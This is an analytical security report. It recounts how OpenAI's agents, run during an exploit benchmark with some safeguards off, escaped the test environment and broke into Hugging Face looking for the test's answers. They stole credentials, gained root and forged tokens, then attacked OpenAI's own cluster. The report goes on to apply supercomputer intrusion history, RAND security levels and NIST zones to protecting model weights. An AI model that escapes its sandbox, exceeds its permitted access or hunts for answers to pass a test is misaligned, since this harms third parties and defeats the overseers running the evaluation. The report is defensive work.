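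Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been running them as agents, which can use a computer and take many steps without a person choosing each one. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. They got out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

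The accounts of what the agents reached come from Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, which caused the intrusion. They agree on the main points but are not independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), is an outside check on how the agents behaved. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

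*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's technical account of an intrusion into its network. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of almost three a minute over four and a half days, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents went through other organizations' systems, then spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

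All four steps of the chain occurred, with some repeated many times:

1. The agents found access credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. With these and flaws in Hugging Face's software, they ran commands on the servers that process users' datasets. In its August technical report, OpenAI counts 41 such servers.
2. They became root on at least one node.
3. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging.
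4. They used some of these to enter further clusters and to download four private code repositories.

OpenAI writes that the agents went from one server to administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. It describes their rights on one cluster as both administrator-equivalent and read-only, so they may have been able to see everything there without changing it. On another cluster, they started a program that had control of the machine it ran on.

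In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and said it was still checking whether customer data was affected. OpenAI later reported that the agents had copied selected rows of private datasets and some private archives. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents changed one private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted the proposal.

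The agents also used four accounts on services other than Hugging Face, all with credentials that had been publicly exposed. They only read data in two of the accounts, and used the other two to store files and relay traffic. One agent also ran commands inside a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, which said its own platform was not compromised.

### Who noticed, and when

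Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the agents. The company later improved its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that alerts had not reached responders quickly enough on the weekend of the attack.

Hugging Face staff then tried to analyze the agents' commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

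OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents from an ExploitGym run scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, and they shut it down. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day. It did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. An intruder also launched attacks from Berkeley in 1986, but staff there had been watching him and could warn his targets.

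SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack techniques were old and only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. The four steps support the claim that the techniques were old, but speed affects which defenses still work. In 2020, Bath closed its cluster about 40 hours after the first warning, with its team working evenings. An intruder who needs 13 hours to reach several clusters would have done so long before the shutdown.

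### Inside OpenAI's research cluster

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained root access to a machine in the research environment and moved to other systems. They obtained full administrator rights on a Kubernetes cluster and access to tokens for three services: OpenAI's secrets store, a cloud permissions manager and an automated software build system. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet.

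The same day, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in shared storage. They used it to make themselves administrators of a server again. The operators of Ebury had also benefited from what other intruders left behind.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and it does not mention access to model weights in its description of these events. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

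The intruders in this case were agents that OpenAI had chosen to run on its own machines, so the case is a poor guide to how easily an outsider could get in. It is better evidence of how far an intruder could go once inside, because the agents had administrator rights by the time an alert led staff to stop them.

### Secrets that belong to programs

Intruders at the supercomputing centers mostly stole people's credentials, while many of the credentials stolen from AI clusters belonged to programs. A training job may fetch data from cloud storage, send its results to a tracking service and download a model from Hugging Face, and it needs a token for each. Programs often receive their tokens as environment variables, which are settings the system passes to a program when it starts. Anyone who can run a job as the same user can often read these variables, and root can read them for every user.

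Programs' tokens, like those that malicious packages steal, work without a second factor. They have no memorized passphrase to protect them and no user to notice an unfamiliar last login. In 2004, San Diego's staff could phone an administrator and ask whether he had just tried to use sudo. To recognize misuse of a program's token, they would have had to know what the program normally does.

A service's credentials can be easier to replace than researchers' keys. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials of its own services without asking anyone, whereas RIKEN had to ask Fugaku's users to revoke theirs at other centers. But Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution, so part of the cleanup still depended on them.

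A stolen signing key is more dangerous than a stolen token because whoever has the key can make new tokens. One agent used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Only replacing the signing key, not canceling the user's own token, would have prevented this, and a company first has to know that someone has taken the key.

Intruders can also reach an AI developer's secrets through the software it installs, as the PyTorch Lightning case showed. In May 2026 an attack through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, reached OpenAI. OpenAI said the intruders had accessed a "limited subset of source code", but Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the company had not specified which code.

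## What the supercomputer cases imply for frontier AI clusters

Nobody has shown that the intruders of 2024 to 2026 copied the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's consent. AI companies publish little about the clusters that hold the weights. The supercomputer cases are much better documented, and they may help predict how an intruder would reach the weights if the two kinds of cluster are similar enough.

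### Users, storage and trust

The research column of this table comes from the cases in earlier sections. The AI column is partly inference, because frontier developers rarely describe their clusters in detail.

| Feature | Research center | Frontier AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Researchers from many institutions, on laptops the center does not control | Employees, mostly on devices the company manages, and AI agents |
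| Shared storage | Home directories and research data that every node mounts | Training data and saved copies of the model that many nodes can read |
| Trust between machines | Shared scheduler secrets and logins without further checks between nodes | Cluster-wide permissions and tokens that belong to programs |
| Patching | Monthly to yearly, because a restart kills users' jobs | At the company's choice, but a restart idles expensive processors |
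| Outside connections | SSH from anywhere and bulk transfers in both directions | Customers' requests, cloud storage, code-sharing sites and software registries |
| Attackers | A teenager, men who sold to the KGB, miners, and many people nobody identified | Criminals, insiders, states and the company's own agents |
| Prize | Computing time, logins for the next center and sometimes research data | Weights, source code and research methods, as well as computing time |

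A training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's weights, so that it can resume after a fault. An AI cluster's shared storage therefore holds the most valuable thing on the site, whereas the intruders on research clusters mostly wanted small files, such as SSH keys.

Supercomputers and AI clusters both use fast networks that let one node read another's memory directly. Guo and colleagues warn in their 2024 guide that such traffic may bypass the kernel and its protections. They also recommend resetting graphics processors between jobs, because one job's data can stay in memory, where the next job could read it. That next job may belong to another research group at a university, or to an AI agent at an AI company.

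Agents make the two kinds of user more alike than the table suggests. Like a university's outside users, an agent runs commands that no staff member has checked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used this freedom to attack the company's own research systems.

The largest difference is how much an intruder can gain. The known miners earned only a few cents for each dollar of computing time they stole, while someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole result of its training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The loss is also permanent, because a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its model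 the way a center can cancel a stolen key.

### The case that the record transfers

Intruders have used the same methods on supercomputers and AI clusters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed the same four steps as the 2004 intruder at American supercomputing centers. In both periods, machines inside the boundary trusted one another and fixes came late. Ray's developers still had not removed its flaw by November 2025.

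Davenport concluded from the attack on Bath that the SSH ecosystem was designed for a world where hostile people were outside, and was not fit for the present one. Ray's developers similarly assumed that threats would come from outside when they placed the security boundary outside the cluster.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, based on published incidents and interviews with 32 experts. Four of these methods involve existing credentials: deceiving people, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, and expanding access already gained. Intruders used all four in the supercomputer cases. The experts judged only eight of the 38 to be feasible for leading state-backed groups but probably not for anyone weaker. Most methods a state might try are therefore also available to criminals, and a state has little reason to use a rare method where a stolen login would work.

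The supercomputer intruders were not especially capable. Investigators traced the 2004 attacks to a 16-year-old. In RAND's scheme, each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can do, so a control that failed against a teenager would also fail against an intelligence agency.

### The case that it does not

A university center cannot inspect its users' laptops or see whether their keys have passphrases. An AI company employs most of its cluster's users, so it can issue their computers, require hardware keys, forbid agent forwarding and close an account everywhere at once. It also does not have to accept SSH connections from the whole internet. When staff of the regional machine Isambard suggested in 2020 that Bath disable all SSH keys, Davenport noted that this would cause Bath's users a lot of trouble. An employer can require such a change despite the trouble.

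An AI company can also afford to patch its cluster. If it rents 100,000 processors at two dollars an hour and a monthly restart takes two hours, each restart costs $400,000, or about 0.3 percent of its $144 million monthly bill. The company can save a checkpoint and stop its own job, whereas Bath had to wait up to a week for other people's jobs to end. Some fixes would still have to wait for the suppliers of file systems and processor drivers.

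The expected attackers are different too. RAND's list includes seven ways of getting physical access, up to an armed break-in, as well as bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate inside the company. None of these methods appear in the supercomputer cases, so a company that copied the security of the best research centers could still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

The argument about attackers is sound, but the one about control is weaker than it seems because some of the victims were employers. Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and the Japanese institute AIST managed their own staff's accounts, but intruders got in through employees' email, browsers and passwords. These laboratories resemble an AI company more closely than Bath does. Money did not prevent trouble at OpenAI either, where staff let a test continue after an alarm.

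An AI company can use the older cases to identify controls that are too weak, but not to confirm that a control would stop a state attacker.

### RAND's security levels

RAND rates a system by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. It defines five security levels (SLs), and each includes the measures of the levels below it:

- SL1 stops amateurs and attackers who try many targets at random.
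- SL2 stops most professionals who put moderate effort into an attack or have no particular target.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5 stops operations that the most capable states give top priority.

SL1 includes multifactor login, and SL2 adds hardware keys for access to sensitive systems. From SL3 on, the company keeps the weights on dedicated machines, sets strict approval rules for anyone who works with them, and has two independent layers of security. At SL4 it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit its output.

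SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An attacker who uses an employee's login and laptop looks like an insider, and RAND writes that the SL3 measures against insiders also reduce the risk from such attackers. On this scale, a company has not dealt with stolen logins, the supercomputer intruders' main method, until it reaches SL3.

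In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. The speaker noted that no developer states its level publicly. The levels also rest on expert judgment. Nobody has tested whether a system with all the SL3 measures would stop a criminal syndicate, and RAND presents its lists of measures as a starting point, not a standard.

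### NIST's four zones

NIST's guidance for supercomputers also fits many AI clusters. The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues divides a system into four zones:

- The access zone has the login nodes, data transfer nodes and web portals. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone has the scheduler and the servers that configure everything else.
- The computing zone has the compute nodes and their fast network.
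- The data storage zone has the parallel file systems and archives.

NIST has since adapted its general security controls to these zones in the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), which became final on 4 May 2026 and lists AI model training among the uses it covers. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline, the middle one of NIST's three standard sets of controls. A cluster that holds frontier weights would probably need more protection.

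In the public draft of the overlay, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) set out who may enter each zone. Every account holder may use the access zone. Users may log in to a compute node only if the scheduler has assigned it to them. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones. Users access their files through the mounted file system.

Administrators also need a route into the management zone that does not overlap with the users' route. The 2024 guide described administrators logging in to the access zone first, where an intruder's altered SSH program could have recorded their passwords. The stricter rule also addresses what happened at Fugaku, where intruders got from a public web page into the network that controls the machine. HPCwire (2023) reports that MIT went further and ended direct root access in its management zone. Administrators there use sudo, which records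 what they do and exposed the 2004 intruder at San Diego.

The draft is less strict once a user is inside. It requires multifactor login to enter the system, but not to move between nodes as the same user. It requires another check when someone changes identity, but an intruder with root can switch accounts without logging in, which bypasses the check. The draft also accepts that encrypting traffic between nodes may not be practical yet, and suggests private networks instead.

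Guo, Licata and colleagues advise centers to log most thoroughly in the management zone, then in the access zone, and least in the storage and computing zones. This order suits a center that mainly fears losing control of its machine. At an AI company the checkpoints are in the storage zone, so the company would also have to log every read of them, as RAND recommends from SL2 upward.

### Which controls broke the chain

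The public cases are a biased sample because they include only intrusions that someone noticed and disclosed. Few of the sites that the Berkeley intruder attacked in 1986 seem to have noticed him. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Successful defenses also produce few reports, since a center that blocks a login with a stolen key has little to report. The table below therefore probably understates both what skilled intruders can do and how often simple controls work.

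| Step | Helped at least once | Failed | Untested in the public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a login | One-time codes at the Tennessee institute, as far as its staff knew | New passwords at Linköping | Hardware keys, keys that expire within a day |
| Becoming root | Current patches on some Stanford machines | A patch without a restart at San Diego | Fast patching against someone with an unknown flaw |
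| Collecting credentials | Passphrases on 197 of the 430 keys stolen at Fugaku | File permissions, wherever an intruder had root | File servers that verify each user, one-time-code secrets on a separate server |
| Entering the next system | A separate sudo password at San Diego | Trusted hosts at San Diego, cluster permissions at Hugging Face | Bath's block on outgoing connections |

One-time codes seem the most likely measure to stop an intruder from getting a login, although the evidence from Tennessee is thin. NERSC's *Cybersecurity Tutorial* calls account theft the most common security incident at that center and gives it as the reason for requiring a second factor. An AI company can give its employees hardware keys, which are harder to defeat than one-time codes. But these keys need a person to press a button, so the access tokens that programs use need other limits, such as a short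 lifetime and a narrow purpose.

Patching has a better record against intruders who want root. It delayed the 2004 intruder at Stanford, and most of the later intruders in Nixon's 2013 account used flaws that already had patches. At SL3, RAND assumes the attacker may know of a flaw that nobody else does, which patching does not help against. Many Ray owners ran Ray as root, so intruders did not need a flaw to gain it. Running jobs as an ordinary user is a comparatively easy change.

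No control in the table kept an intruder with root from reading the files on a machine. The controls that helped made the stolen files unusable, or at least delayed their use. An AI company should therefore assume that root on a node exposes every credential on it, and leave as few there as possible.

Whether staff can stop an intruder before he enters the next system depends mainly on how quickly they react. A response as slow as Bath's would have come too late to stop the agents at Hugging Face. Decoys can give staff some time, as Berkeley Lab's fake files did in 1986, and RAND includes decoys among its SL3 measures.

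### What segmentation can do

Segmentation, or dividing a cluster into separate parts, limits the damage an intruder can do after getting in. It would not have kept out an intruder with a valid stolen login, because the login node would have admitted him to whatever part the real owner used. NSC, the center in Linköping, warns its users that a stolen account puts one project's data at risk, and that all projects are at risk if the intruder becomes an administrator. On a divided cluster, an intruder who became an administrator in one part would expose only the projects in that part.

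In the earlier example, root on a cluster of 400 users gave an intruder about a 98 percent chance of finding a login that worked elsewhere. Now divide that cluster into ten parts with 40 users each. Root in one part exposes 40 people, each with a 1 percent chance of holding such a login, and the intruder's chance is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33 percent

On an undivided cluster, users would have to be ten times as careful to get the same result, with a chance of 0.1 percent each. Dividing the cluster is probably easier than changing 400 people's habits that much.

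The calculation assumes that the parts share nothing an intruder can misuse, so each needs its own login node, storage and scheduler secret. If one administrator connects to all ten parts from the same workstation, an intruder could use that workstation to reach them all. San Diego's management host was a connection of this kind. At an AI company, the equivalent could be a secrets store or a build system that serves every cluster, and OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for both kinds of system.

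Training also limits how finely a company can divide its cluster, because the nodes that train a model exchange data constantly and have to be in the same part. If a one-terabyte model is spread over 100 nodes, an intruder with root on one of them finds about 10 gigabytes of weights in its memory. If that node can also read complete checkpoints from shared storage, the intruder gets the whole terabyte. The company could let each node read only its own share, and let only a few closely watched machines assemble the whole. The storage server would have to enforce this, because an intruder with root controls everything on the node. The fast network would need similar limits, or the intruder might read the remaining shares directly from other nodes' memory.

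RAND recommends a comparable restriction for people at SL3, where authorized staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. Most staff who use a model never need to read its weights file.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Weights take much longer to copy than SSH keys. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of frontier models can take up terabytes and would probably grow. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes

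- 8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 Gbit/s
- 8 × 10^12 / 10^8 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 Mbit/s

A company that limits outgoing data to 100 Mbit/s therefore has most of a day to notice the theft of a terabyte and cut the connection. Whether that is enough time depends on its staff. The next table lists three delays from the earlier cases and, for each, the highest rate at which copying a terabyte would have taken longer than the delay.

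| Delay | Case | Highest safe rate for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Bath, from the first warning to the shutdown | 56 Mbit/s |
| 8 days | Oak Ridge in 2011, from the phishing email to the disconnection | 12 Mbit/s |
| 6 weeks | The shortest time that intruders were in European centers before the alarm of May 2020, on Karlsruhe's dates | 2.2 Mbit/s |

Any of these rates would be too slow for a research center, because its researchers need to send out large results. The fastest science networks would carry a terabyte in under two minutes. A training cluster takes in a lot of data but has little reason to send much out, so an AI company can set a low limit on outbound traffic.

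Outbound traffic is harder to limit on the servers that answer customers, which hold the weights in memory and have to send text out all day. At roughly four bytes per token, 2.2 Mbit/s is enough for about 6 billion tokens a day, and a popular commercial service probably needs far more. Demand also varies, so a limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves spare bandwidth at night that an intruder could use to copy the weights.

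A limit on outgoing bandwidth has to apply to the connection the servers share. If each of 1,000 servers may send 100 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls all of them can take a terabyte in 80 seconds. The limit also has to be in separate hardware, as RAND recommends at SL4, because an intruder with root access to a server can turn off a software limit on it. An intruder can also shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, with some loss of quality, and cuts the time to send a terabyte of weights at 100 Mbit/s from 22 hours to five and a half.

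Outbound limits do little to protect source code and research methods, because a gigabyte of code takes only 80 seconds to transfer at 100 Mbit/s. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to such know-how, which a thief can sometimes carry away in a few lines of code or a short conversation. They count 44 ways to steal it and rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means giving each person and system only the part they need. They add network segmentation at the third of five levels. At the top two, they expect a company may need isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work and travel.
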